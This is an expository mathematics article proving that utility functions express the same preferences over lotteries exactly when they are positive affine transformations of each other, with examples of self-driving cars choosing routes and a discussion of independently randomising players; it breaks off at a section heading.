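# When two utility functions express the same preferences over mixed strategies

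## Games, random choice and utility

A payoff table is the standard way to write down a game. For every combination of the players' choices, it gives each player a number, and a higher number means that the player likes that combination better. Tables with very different numbers can express the same preferences. If the players may choose at random, two tables express the same preferences exactly when each player's payoffs in one table can be turned into that player's payoffs in the other by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation.

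The phrase "exactly when" combines two claims. The first is that a positive affine transformation never changes a player's preferences, which takes a few lines of algebra to prove. The converse, that any other transformation changes at least one preference, is harder to prove and goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s.

### Outcomes, profiles and lotteries

A game here has finitely many players, each with a finite list of *pure strategies*, the definite choices open to her. An *outcome*, or pure strategy profile, consists of one pure strategy for each player. A player's *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, her payoff. The payoff reflects whatever she cares about, which may include what happens to other people, and need not be an amount of money.

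Players can also leave the choice to chance, for instance by tossing a coin between two routes. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's own pure strategies. A *mixed strategy profile* consists of one such distribution per player, and the players draw from them independently. The probability of an outcome is therefore a product: the chance that player 1 picks her part of it, times the chance that player 2 picks hers, and so on. A player's *expected utility* is the average of her payoffs with these products as weights. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, defines it in this way, and in slightly simpler notation the formula is

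$$u(\sigma)=\sum_{s}\sigma^1(s^1)\cdot\ldots\cdot\sigma^n(s^n)\cdot u(s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the mixed strategy profile, $s$ runs over all the outcomes, and $\sigma^i(s^i)$ is the probability with which player $i$ picks the strategy $s^i$.

A *lottery* is a list of non-negative probabilities, one for each outcome, that sum to one. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, draw the lotteries over two prizes as the points of a line segment and those over three prizes as the points of a triangle. Every mixed strategy profile produces a lottery, but some lotteries can arise only if players correlate their random choices. The expected utility of a lottery is again the average of the payoffs, weighted by the lottery's probabilities.

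A *preference ordering* ranks lotteries or mixed strategy profiles. It must be complete, meaning that for any two of them the player either prefers one or is indifferent. It must also be transitive, meaning that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C. Comparing expected utilities always yields such an ordering because they are real numbers, as *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) states for mixed strategy profiles.

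Game theory assumes that each person's preferences come from a utility function, which does not follow from the fact that every utility function yields a preference ordering. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a chapter of his textbook, describes a well-known difficulty with this assumption. People first choose between 2 million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10 million, an 89% chance of 2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of 2 million and a 10% chance of 10 million, with nothing otherwise. A significant fraction of subjects take the certain 2 million in the first case and the 10% chance of 10 million in the second. No utility function can produce that pair of choices. Replacing an 89% chance of 2 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both of the first options gives the second options, and it changes both expected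 utilities by the same amount. So if the certain 2 million has the higher expected utility in the first case, the 11% chance of 2 million must have the higher expected utility in the second.

The choices in that experiment were hypothetical, and Osborne reports few such inconsistencies when the stakes are small enough for researchers to pay. He still calls the evidence at least suggestive. Results about utility functions therefore apply to a person only to the extent that expected utility describes their preferences.

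### Two cars and three passengers

Often one party, the *agent*, makes choices on behalf of another, the *principal*, whose interests are at stake. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies *delegation games*, in which only the agents move and each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for their principals.

The running example has two self-driving cars, each of which takes either route A (the Autobahn) or route B (the beachfront). A car gets 6 for route A and 2 for route B. If both cars take the same route, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on route A and by 2 on route B. Outcomes are written with the first car's route first, so the first car's payoff is 6 − 3 = 3 at (A,A), 6 at (A,B), 2 at (B,A) and 2 − 2 = 0 at (B,B).

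Three passengers invented for this report, P1, P2 and P3, are possible principals for the first car. They replace the passenger that Sourbut and colleagues gave it because they make the comparisons clearer.

| | (A,A) | (A,B) | (B,A) | (B,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| P1 (invented) | 23 | 53 | 13 | −7 |
| P2 (invented) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| P3 (invented) | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

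P2 clearly disagrees with the car. The car's best outcome is (A,B), the Autobahn without the other car, while P2's is the beachfront without the other car, and P2 ranks both Autobahn outcomes below both beachfront ones. It is harder to tell by eye whether P1 and P3 agree with the car. Both rank the four outcomes in the same order as the car does, but P3's payoffs match the car's at three outcomes and P1's match at none.

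Now let the cars randomise. If the first car takes route A with probability $p$ and the second takes it with probability $q$, the first car's expected utility is

$$3pq+6p(1-q)+2(1-p)q+0\cdot(1-p)(1-q)=6p+2q-5pq.$$

When both cars toss a fair coin, for example, each outcome has probability 1/4 and the first car's expected utility is 2.75. This is slightly worse than the 3 it gets when both cars take route A for certain.

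### Why a positive affine transformation changes nothing

Suppose that a second utility function $v$ satisfies $v(s)=a\cdot u(s)+b$ at every outcome $s$, where $a$ is greater than zero and neither $a$ nor $b$ depends on the outcome. Take any lottery $L$, which gives outcome $s$ the probability $L(s)$. Its expected utility under $v$ is

$$E_L[v]=\sum_s L(s)\,(a\,u(s)+b)=a\sum_s L(s)\,u(s)+b\sum_s L(s)=a\,E_L[u]+b.$$

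The last step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one. Now compare $L$ with any other lottery $M$. The constant $b$ appears in both expected utilities and cancels:

$$E_L[v]-E_M[v]=a\,(E_L[u]-E_M[u]).$$

Because $a$ is positive, the two differences are both positive, both negative or both zero. So $u$ and $v$ rank every pair of lotteries the same way, including ties. Each mixed strategy profile produces a lottery, so $u$ and $v$ also rank every pair of profiles the same way, which proves the easy direction.

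For example, multiplying the car's payoffs by 10 and subtracting 7 gives 23, 53, 13 and −7, which are P1's payoffs. P1's expected utility is 20.5 from two fair coins and 23 from (A,A) for certain. P1 therefore prefers (A,A) by 2.5, and the car also prefers it, by 0.25. P1 and the car agree about every gamble over the routes, even though their payoffs have no number in common.

To preserve preferences, $a$ must be positive and $b$ must be the same for every outcome. A negative $a$ reverses every strict preference, because it changes the sign of the difference in expected utility between two lotteries, and $a = 0$ makes the player indifferent between all lotteries. If $b$ varied between outcomes, it could change their order. For example, adding 5 to the car's payoff at (B,B) alone raises the worst of the four outcomes from 0 to 5, above (A,A) at 3 and (B,A) at 2.

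Some features of a payoff table therefore carry no information about preferences. The car's payoff at (A,B) is twice its payoff at (A,A), but P1's payoffs there are 53 and 23, so the ratio depends on the scale. The minus sign on P1's −7 is also meaningless. P1's payoffs span 60 points and the car's span 6, but that is no reason to think P1 cares ten times as much about the route.

### Why the order of the outcomes is not enough

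If nobody randomised, a much weaker condition would be enough, because any change that keeps the payoffs in the same order preserves every choice between sure outcomes. It can still change choices that involve lotteries. For example, squaring the utilities 0, 0.7 and 1 gives 0, 0.49 and 1, which keeps their order. Suppose a player can have either the middle outcome for sure or a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The gamble has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 under both functions, because squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The player prefers the sure outcome under the original function, where its utility is 0.7, but prefers the gamble after squaring, when the sure outcome's utility is only 0.49.

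Under the original utilities, the gamble is preferred when the chance of the best outcome exceeds 70%. Under the squared utilities, it is preferred when that chance exceeds 49%. The two functions therefore give different preferences for any chance between 49% and 70%, not just 60%.

A player's attitude to risk lies in where the middle outcome sits between the best and the worst, and the order alone leaves that open. Osborne gives two extreme cases. With utilities 10, 9 and 0, the player keeps the middle outcome unless the gamble offers the best one with a probability of at least 9/10. With 10, 1 and 0, she gambles as soon as that probability passes 1/10. Somebody who knew only that she ranks the three outcomes in this order would have no idea which of the two she was. (With only two outcomes the problem doesn't arise. A player who prefers winning to losing will plausibly prefer whichever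 lottery makes a win more likely.)

The same thing happens in the two-car game with P3. Suppose the second car takes route B for certain, while the first takes route A with probability 0.4 and route B otherwise. The result is (A,B) with probability 0.4 and (B,B) with probability 0.6. The car's expected utility is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and P3's is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Both get 3 at (A,A), so the car prefers (A,A) and P3 prefers the mixture, although they rank all four sure outcomes alike and their payoffs differ in only one cell. P1 has the same preferences as the car over all mixed strategies, even though their payoffs differ in every cell.

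A disagreement like P3's is easy to overlook in a larger table. In an exercise from *Decision Theory*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, students have to decide whether two tables for a game with nine outcomes express the same preferences over lotteries. Player 1's payoffs are 2, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0, −2, 1, −1 in one table and 12, 5, −3, 5, 3, 3, −1, 5, 1 in the other. Doubling each number in the first list and adding 3 gives the second list, except for the first entry, where the rule gives 7 and the table has 12. That difference changes player 1's preferences. In the first table, player 1 is indifferent between an outcome worth 1 and an even chance of the outcomes worth 2 and 0. In the second, player 1 prefers the even chance, which is worth 7.5 on average, to the certain outcome, which is worth 5.

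The same check also succeeds for Player 2. Her payoffs are −2, 1, 7, 10, 4, 4, 1, 7, −5 in the first table and −1, 0, 2, 3, 1, 1, 0, 2, −2 in the second. Each payoff in the first table is three times the corresponding payoff in the second, plus 1.

Osborne remarks that it is easier to show that two tables differ than to show that they agree, because a single pair of lotteries that they rank differently proves a difference, while agreement has to hold for infinitely many pairs. For player 2, the easy direction shows that the rule "three times plus one" guarantees agreement on all those pairs. The algebra so far does not show whether two utility functions can agree on every pair of lotteries without such a rule connecting them.

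## How preferences over lotteries fix a utility function

If two utility functions rank every pair of lotteries the same way, then one is a positive affine transformation of the other. To prove this, consider a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. For each outcome, some value of p makes this lottery exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. For a player with utilities 0, 0.7 and 1, that value is 70% for the middle outcome. Every other utility function that describes her preferences must also give 70%, so its values for the best and worst outcomes determine its value for the middle one.

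We can also use the same question to construct a utility function from a person's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that this works whenever the person's preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms. In the first edition (1944), they stated the axioms, discussed them mainly in words, and promised to publish a proof in a journal. They instead included the proof in an appendix to the second edition (1947).

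Later writers revised the axioms. The four now usually used come from a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, on the HET Website, an online reference on the history of economic thought, uses these four and notes that the original list had no explicit independence axiom.

### Four conditions on preferences

The axioms involve mixtures of lotteries. To mix lotteries $L$ and $N$, we toss a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$, then play $L$ on heads and $N$ on tails. The result, $\alpha L+(1-\alpha)N$, is again a lottery, and its probabilities are averages of those in $L$ and $N$, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. For example, if $L$ gives a prize with probability 0.2 and $N$ gives it with probability 0.6, a fair coin toss between them gives it with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

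Because a lottery is only a list of probabilities, the theory treats the two-stage game and the equivalent single draw as the same lottery. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, admits that they are not psychologically identical, since some people might find two stages more exciting. This definition of a lottery excludes anyone who cares about that excitement for its own sake, even before the axioms are applied.

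The first two axioms, *completeness* and *transitivity*, are required of any preference ordering. Completeness means that somebody offered $50 for certain or an 80% chance of $100 can say which she would rather have, or that she doesn't mind. The usual reason for assuming this is that she will have to choose anyway, which is a rather weak reason because people can pick something without preferring it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always decide. They expected a theory without completeness to need a utility with several dimensions, but did not develop one. Denti's MIT lecture notes, *Expected Utility* (2015), cite a later theory by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok that uses a set of utility functions for one person. In that theory, she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set ranks it at least as high.

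By transitivity, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. If she preferred water to tea instead, she would pay a little each time to swap her drink for one she prefers, and after three payments she would have the drink she started with.

That argument concerns strict preferences, and transitivity is harder to defend for indifference. In Fishburn's example, a person surely prefers $36 to $35, but she may be indifferent between each of these sums and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. In Denti's more extreme example, somebody is indifferent between any two sums that differ by less than some tiny amount. By transitivity, she must then be indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. This matters because the construction that follows needs a single probability at which the person is indifferent, and the person in Fishburn's example might well name a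 range.

*Continuity* rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, would decide the choice. If someone prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$, and another is worse. For example, someone who ranks $100 above $50 and $50 above nothing will give up the $50 for a high enough chance of $100, and will keep it if the chance is low enough.

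This seems harmless for sums of money, so Fishburn tests it on a gamble that risks death. A person can take $1 for certain, or she can take a gamble that pays $2 unless a new penny lands heads on all $n$ flips, in which case she is executed. If she takes the $1 however large $n$ is, she violates continuity. With 100 flips the chance of execution is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>, and Fishburn thinks that many people would accept the gamble for some large $n$. People who defend the axiom often point out that almost everybody risks death by crossing streets and driving cars. Somebody who refuses the gamble for every $n$ may still have orderly preferences. As Fishburn reports, Hausner (1954) dropped continuity and obtained a ranked list of utility functions, in which a lower function matters only when the functions above it are tied. In the penny case, the top function would measure the chance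 of staying alive, and money would only break ties.

*Independence* means that $L$ is at least as good as $M$ exactly when $\alpha L+(1-\alpha)N$ is at least as good as $\alpha M+(1-\alpha)N$, for any $N$ and any positive probability $\alpha$. The standard defence is that she plays $N$ in both mixtures if the coin lands tails, so her preference between the mixtures should depend only on her preference between $L$ and $M$, the options she plays on heads.

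Independence can also help people to make up their minds, and Fishburn gives an example. A safer gamble pays $50 with probability 10%, $80 with probability 45% and $100 with probability 45%. A riskier gamble pays nothing with probability 2%, $80 with probability 45% and $100 with probability 53%. It is hard to choose between them as they stand. But both consist of a 90% chance of playing an even gamble between $80 and $100, plus a 10% chance of something else. In the safer gamble that something else is $50 for certain, and in the riskier one it is an 80% chance of $100. Somebody who knows that she prefers the 80% chance of $100 to the certain $50 should therefore take the riskier gamble. (Independence is also the axiom that people violate in the choices over 2 and 10 million dollars that Osborne describes.)

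### Building the function

Completeness and transitivity let the person rank any finite list of outcomes, so the list has a best outcome and a worst one. If several tie for either place, we can choose any of them. We assume for now that she strictly prefers the best to the worst. We write $G_p$ for the gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst outcome otherwise. Denti proves the theorem by comparing everything else with these gambles.

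Independence implies that she prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one. For example, $G_{0.8}$ and $G_{0.5}$ both contain a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. They differ only in the remaining 30%, which goes to the best outcome in $G_{0.8}$ and to the worst in $G_{0.5}$. By independence, the shared 70% makes no difference, so she prefers $G_{0.8}$. The same argument works for any $G_q$ and $G_p$ with $q$ greater than $p$, where the part that differs has probability $q-p$.

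For any outcome $s$ strictly between the best and the worst, continuity then gives a probability $p$ at which she is indifferent between $s$ and $G_p$. For small $p$ she prefers $s$, and for large $p$ she prefers $G_p$. Let the borderline $p_s$ be the least upper bound of the $p$ for which $s$ is at least as good as $G_p$. If she strictly preferred $s$ to $G_{p_s}$, then by continuity she would still prefer $s$ to a gamble with a slightly higher chance of the best outcome, so the borderline would be higher. If she strictly preferred $G_{p_s}$ to $s$, she would likewise still prefer a gamble with a slightly lower chance of the best outcome, so the borderline would be lower. By completeness, she must be indifferent between $s$ and $G_{p_s}$. This probability is unique because she strictly prefers higher chances of the best outcome to lower ones.

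We define her utility function by $u(s)=p_s$, with $u=1$ for the best outcome and $u=0$ for the worst. We still have to show that its expected value ranks all lotteries correctly, not just the sure outcomes.

Take any lottery $L$ and replace its outcomes one at a time. Wherever $L$ gives the outcome $s$, give the gamble $G_{u(s)}$ instead. She is indifferent between $s$ and that gamble, so by independence she is indifferent between the lottery before the replacement and the lottery after it. By transitivity she is still indifferent after all the replacements. What remains is a gamble between the best and the worst outcome alone, and its chance of the best outcome is

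$$\sum_s L(s)\,u(s)=E_L[u].$$

So every lottery is as good to her as a gamble whose chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility. Since she prefers higher chances of the best outcome, she prefers $L$ to $M$ exactly when $E_L[u] > E_M[u]$.

Suppose a person's utilities for the worst, middle and best outcomes are 0, 0.7 and 1. One lottery gives her the best outcome with probability 20%, the middle one with probability 50% and the worst with probability 30%. Replacing the middle outcome with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst raises the total chance of the best outcome to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. A second lottery gives the middle outcome with probability 80% and the worst with probability 20%, and the same replacement makes the chance of the best outcome 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. She therefore prefers the second lottery, even though it can never give her the best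 outcome in its original form.

The axioms are also necessary, because anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function satisfies all four. Completeness and transitivity hold because expected utilities are real numbers. Independence holds because the common part of two mixtures adds the same amount to both expected utilities. Continuity holds because a small enough change in the probabilities changes the expected utility arbitrarily little. So no utility function with finite values can describe the person who refuses the penny gamble for every $n$.

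Fishburn illustrates the measurement with a builder who must decide what to bid for a job that will cost him $200,000. Orders are scarce, and he would take the job at a loss of up to $10,000. He is indifferent between a certain profit of $10,000 and an even chance of losing $10,000 or making $100,000. He is also indifferent between a certain profit of $50,000 and a gamble with an 80% chance of making $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing $10,000. If the loss of $10,000 has utility 0 and the profit of $100,000 has utility 1, then the profit of $10,000 has utility 0.5 and the profit of $50,000 has utility 0.8. Not getting the job also has utility 0, because he is indifferent between that and losing $10,000. The expected utility of a bid is therefore the chance that it wins times the utility of the resulting profit. With the builder's own estimates of those chances, the best bid is about $206,000.

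### Why the function is unique

The construction assigned 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, but any two numbers would have worked as long as the best outcome got the larger one. The uniqueness theorem is that once these two numbers are chosen, the preferences determine every other utility.

Suppose that the expected values of $u$ and $v$ both rank all lotteries the way she does. Let $\overline{s}$ be her best outcome and $\underline{s}$ her worst, and assume again that she strictly prefers the best. For any outcome $s$ she is indifferent between $s$ and the gamble $G_{p_s}$, so the two must have equal expected utility under $u$:

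$$u(s)=p_s\,u(\overline{s})+(1-p_s)\,u(\underline{s}).$$

Solving for $p_s$ gives the position of $s$ between the two ends of the scale. The same equation holds for $v$ with the same $p_s$, because the probability comes from her preferences and not from either function. Hence

$$\frac{u(s)-u(\underline{s})}{u(\overline{s})-u(\underline{s})}=p_s=\frac{v(s)-v(\underline{s})}{v(\overline{s})-v(\underline{s})}.$$

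Rearranging this for $v(s)$ gives

$$v(s)=a\,u(s)+b,\qquad a=\frac{v(\overline{s})-v(\underline{s})}{u(\overline{s})-u(\underline{s})},\qquad b=v(\underline{s})-a\,u(\underline{s}).$$

Neither $a$ nor $b$ depends on $s$. Both differences in the fraction for $a$ are positive because both functions assign a higher value to the best outcome than to the worst. Therefore $a$ is positive, which completes the proof.

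For instance, suppose $u$ assigns 0, 0.7 and 1 to the worst, middle and best outcomes, and $v$ assigns 20 to the worst and 70 to the best. If $v$ expresses the same preferences as $u$, the middle outcome must lie 70% of the way from 20 to 70, at 55, so $v = 50u + 20$. If $v$ assigned it 50 instead, it would lie only 60% of the way up. A player with those payoffs would trade the middle outcome for a lottery with a 65% chance of the best outcome and a 35% chance of the worst, but a player with utility function $u$ would refuse.

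If the two payoff tables are given, the proof does not need the axioms. Every outcome's payoff lies between the lowest and the highest, so the formula for $p_s$ always gives a probability. With $n$ outcomes, the proof needs only the best outcome, the worst outcome and the $n-2$ probabilities for the outcomes in between. These determine her preference between any two of the infinitely many lotteries.

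In the two-car game, the car's best outcome is (A,B), with a payoff of 6, and its worst is (B,B), with a payoff of 0. The car is therefore indifferent between (A,A), with a payoff of 3, and a 50% chance of (A,B) with (B,B) otherwise. For (B,A), with a payoff of 2, the probability is one third. P1's payoffs run from −7 to 53 and give the same two probabilities, since 23 is halfway up that range and 13 is a third of the way. P3's payoffs give 30% and 20%. The car and P3 disagreed about whether to exchange (A,A) for a 40% chance of (A,B) because the car requires at least 50% and P3 requires only 30%.

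The uniqueness result requires that preferences go by the expected value of $v$. With utilities 0, 0.7 and 1, squaring each lottery's expected utility under $u$ leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, because squaring keeps non-negative numbers in order. A 60% chance of the best outcome scores 0.36 and the middle outcome scores 0.49, so the middle outcome is still preferred. Squaring the utilities before averaging reverses that preference, as in the earlier example. The squared expected utilities therefore represent the same preferences without being a positive affine transformation of expected utility, but they are not the expected values of any utilities assigned to the outcomes. Fishburn makes this point explicitly. HET Website omits the condition when it states the uniqueness result, although its proof relies on it.

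### Parallel planes

The theorem can be illustrated with a triangle of lotteries over three outcomes, whose corners are the sure outcomes. With utilities 0, 0.7 and 1, the player is indifferent between the middle corner and the point 70% of the way along the edge from the worst corner to the best. Every lottery on the straight line between those two points has expected utility 0.7, so she is indifferent among them. The lotteries with expected utility 0.35 lie on a parallel line, from the point halfway between the worst and middle corners to the point 35% of the way from the worst corner to the best.

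Independence makes the indifference lines straight and parallel. If she is indifferent between two lotteries, she is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two, and those mixtures fill the straight segment between them. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion shrinks the segment towards that third lottery but keeps its direction, and she is still indifferent between its ends. With four outcomes, the triangle becomes a solid with four corners, and parallel planes replace the lines. The same holds in higher dimensions, since a function that respects mixtures on a convex set (one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points) is a linear function plus a constant. Mongin (2001) cites this fact in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*.

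A positive affine transformation changes the labels on the lines but doesn't move the lines. For example, the line labeled 0.7 might now be labeled 55, and the labels still increase in the same direction. But squaring the utilities before averaging moves the lines. The line from the middle corner would then meet the opposite edge at 49% instead of 70%, and the two players disagree about the lotteries between the old line and the new one.

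Suppose two players have the same indifference lines but opposite preferences, so that each prefers $L$ to $M$ exactly when the other prefers $M$ to $L$. If $u$ and $v$ are their utility functions, then $-v$ ranks lotteries in the same order as $u$. By the uniqueness theorem, $-v$ is a positive affine transformation of $u$, so $v=a\,u+b$ with $a$ negative. For example, if the first player has utilities 0, 0.7 and 1 for the three outcomes, the second has utilities 1, 0.3 and 0, or some positive affine transformation of them.

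Two players who rank the sure outcomes in opposite orders can still agree about a gamble. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 1, 0.7 and 0 for the first player and 0, 0.5 and 1 for the second. A gamble with a 60% chance of the first player's best outcome and a 40% chance of her worst is worth 0.6 to her and 0.4 to the second player. Both prefer the middle outcome, so they have a common interest in avoiding the gamble, which can't be inferred from their rankings of the sure outcomes alone.

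The remaining case is a person who is indifferent between all lotteries. Every utility function that represents her preferences is constant. If $u$ is always 3 and $v$ is always 8, then $v=u+5$, so the theorem still holds with $a=1$. But $v=2u+2$ also holds, and any other positive $a$ works with a suitable $b$, whereas $a$ and $b$ are unique for everyone else.

### What the numbers mean

The zero and unit of a temperature scale are arbitrary in the same way. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so 0, 70 and 100 degrees become 32, 158 and 212. On both scales, the middle temperature is 70% of the way from the lowest to the highest, but it makes no sense to say that 100 degrees Celsius is "twice as hot" as 50. Measurement theorists call such a scale an *interval scale*. Similarly, a statement about utilities is meaningful if it stays true under every positive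 affine transformation.

Ratios of utility differences pass this test, because subtracting cancels $b$ and dividing cancels $a$. For the utilities 0, 0.7 and 1, the step from the worst outcome to the middle is 7/3 times as large as the step from the middle to the best. For 20, 55 and 70, the steps are 35 and 15, so the ratio is again 7/3. This ratio gives the odds at which the player is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, which are 7 to 3 in favour of the best.

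Utility levels fail the test, as the car's payoffs and P1's showed. Fishburn's builder can put the zero at the loss of $10,000 just because that makes the arithmetic easier. The size of a single difference in utility also fails, because it depends on the unit.

The ratio 7/3 describes preferences over lotteries. The axioms don't support the further claim that getting the middle outcome instead of the worst brings 7/3 times as much satisfaction as going from the middle to the best. For the builder, the first $20,000 above his maximum loss accounts for half of the scale, the next $40,000 for 0.3 and the last $50,000 for 0.2. These numbers describe the gambles he accepts. He may accept them because additional money matters less to him once he has some, or because he dislikes risk as such, and we cannot tell which from his choices between lotteries. Fishburn therefore treats strength of preference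 in a different chapter, where the person also judges directly whether one difference between alternatives is greater than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expected value it is legitimate to calculate.

Comparisons between persons fail for the same reason as levels do, since each person's scale has its own zero and its own unit.

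### Mixtures of other things

The construction above used a best and a worst outcome. A finite list always has both, but an infinite list may have neither. For example, if the outcomes are sums of money with no upper limit, there is no best one. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility*, Herstein and Milnor (1953) proved a version of the theorem that allows infinitely many outcomes and needs weaker axioms.

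We can also construct the function without a best and a worst outcome, by giving utilities 0 and 1 to any two alternatives $R$ and $S$ with $S$ preferred. The utility of an alternative between them is its indifference probability, as before. For an alternative $P$ above $S$, we use a gamble that includes $P$. If she is indifferent between $S$ for certain and a 25% chance of $P$ with $R$ otherwise, then 1 = 0.25 × $u(P)$, so $u(P)$ is 4. For an alternative $Q$ below $R$, she compares $R$ for certain with a gamble between $S$ and $Q$. If she is indifferent when the chance of $S$ is 80%, then 0 = 0.8 + 0.2 × $u(Q)$, so $u(Q)$ is −4. Fishburn checks that these utilities are consistent however wide the range of alternatives, and that the resulting function is again unique up to a positive affine transformation.

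Herstein and Milnor also replaced lotteries with the more general *mixture set*, which is any collection of things together with an operation that combines two of them in given proportions. The operation must satisfy three rules. Mixing $x$ and $y$ with all the weight on $x$ gives $x$. Mixing $x$ and $y$ with weight $\lambda$ on $x$ is the same as mixing $y$ and $x$ with weight $1-\lambda$ on $y$. Mixing $x$ and $y$ with weight $\lambda$ on $x$, and then mixing the result with $y$ with weight $\mu$ on the result, gives a mixture of $x$ and $y$ with weight $\lambda\mu$ on $x$. Lotteries and the points of any convex set satisfy these rules.

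As Denti explains, their axioms are a complete and transitive ranking, a continuity condition and a weak form of independence. Continuity requires the weights at which a mixture of $x$ and $y$ is at least as good as $z$ to form a closed set, so if a sequence of such weights approaches a limit, the mixture at the limit is also at least as good as $z$. The same must hold for mixtures that are at most as good as $z$. Independence applies only to indifference and equal weights: if she is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, she is also indifferent between an even mixture of $x$ and $z$ and an even mixture of $y$ and $z$. Repeated halving extends this to quarters, eighths and so on, but Denti warns that the theorem is much harder to prove from these axioms.

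Continuity is a stronger assumption here than it looks. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, combine the closed-set condition with the Archimedean condition, the version of continuity in the penny example. They find that together the two conditions rule out preferences that are transitive but incomplete, except in trivial cases. Anyone who assumes both for mathematical convenience therefore also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the person can compare any two options. No observation could refute either condition, even in principle.

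Mongin shows that the more general setting of mixture sets includes some very odd cases. One of his examples has three elements, and mixing two of them in any proportion simply gives one of the two. Mixing $x$ and $y$ gives $y$, mixing $y$ and $z$ gives $z$, and mixing $z$ and $x$ gives $x$. The three rules hold, but a utility function that respects mixtures must give $x$ and $y$ the same value because their mixture is $y$, and likewise for the other pairs. So the theorem applies here only to somebody who is indifferent between all three.

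Mongin finds one way in which the weaker rules matter for lotteries. With them, the theorem doesn't need the full assumption that people judge every multi-stage gamble only by its overall chances. For example, one gamble gives a 1/4 chance of $3 and a 3/4 chance of a second gamble, which pays $1 with probability 1/3 and $2 with probability 2/3. Swapping the $1 and the $3 leaves the overall chances at 1/4 for $1, 1/2 for $2 and 1/4 for $3, but the three rules do not make the two versions the same lottery. Mongin doubts that the weaker assumption is worth much, since a framework so weak cannot even define a simple lottery with three prizes. He recommends either adding rules until the mixture set is equivalent to a convex set, or assuming a convex set from the start.

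For a finite game, the lotteries over outcomes already form a convex set, so the generality isn't needed. But a mixture of two mixed strategy profiles need not be a mixed strategy profile. For example, an even mixture of (A,A) and (B,B) puts both cars on the same route, which is equally likely to be A or B. Cars that randomise independently cannot produce this mixture, because if (A,A) and (B,B) both have positive probability, each car sometimes takes each route, so (A,B) has positive probability too. The independence axiom is a condition on mixtures, and the uniqueness proof compares each outcome with a mixture of the best and the worst, so neither carries over automatically to players who choose their strategies separately.

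## When the players randomise independently

If the two cars choose their routes independently, the chance of (A,A) times the chance of (B,B) equals the chance of (A,B) times the chance of (B,A), because both products come to $p(1-p)q(1-q)$. An even mixture of (A,A) and (B,B) violates this equation, since the first product is 1/4 and the second is 0. A lottery over four outcomes has three free probabilities, but a profile for the two cars has only two, so the profiles form a curved surface inside the solid of lotteries. The difference is much greater in larger games. With ten players and two strategies each, a lottery has 1,023 free probabilities and a profile has ten.

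This might matter for uniqueness, because two utility functions can differ more easily if they have to agree on fewer comparisons. For example, P3 and the car agree about every sure outcome but have different preferences. Two functions might likewise agree about every mixed strategy profile without being positive affine transformations of each other.

Sourbut and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. They define a mixed strategy profile as one distribution per player, and they cite a standard textbook for the uniqueness theorem. In a footnote, they treat the profiles of such games as equivalent to distributions over outcomes, which is wrong when players randomise independently. Their conclusion is still true, but it needs a different proof.

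### Where the usual proof breaks down

The usual proof compares each outcome with gambles between the best outcome and the worst. Independent players can produce those gambles if the best and worst outcomes differ in only one player's choice. The first car's best outcome is (A,B) and its worst is (B,B), so the second car can take route B for certain while the first randomises. The usual proof therefore works unchanged for the first car.

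It doesn't work for P4, one of two further invented passengers.

| | (A,A) | (A,B) | (B,A) | (B,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4 (invented) | 20 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| P5 (invented) | 20 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

P4's best outcome is (A,A) and the worst is (B,B), so a gamble between them would require both cars to switch routes together. The closest substitute is for both cars to take route A with the same probability $p$, independently of each other. P4's expected utility is then

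$$20p^2+4p(1-p)+8(1-p)p=8p^2+12p,$$

which rises from 0 to 20 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. At $p = 1/2$ it equals 8, so P4 is indifferent between (B,A) and two fair coins.

In the usual proof, an indifference like this one would determine the utility of (B,A). Here it doesn't, because the two coins can also produce (A,B) and (B,A). P5 gets 9 from (B,A) and (20 + 7 + 9 + 0)/4 = 9 from the two coins, so P5 is also indifferent, even though the payoffs at (B,A) are different. Each comparison gives an equation with several unknown utilities, and we have to show that the equations together have only one solution.

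### The largest difference

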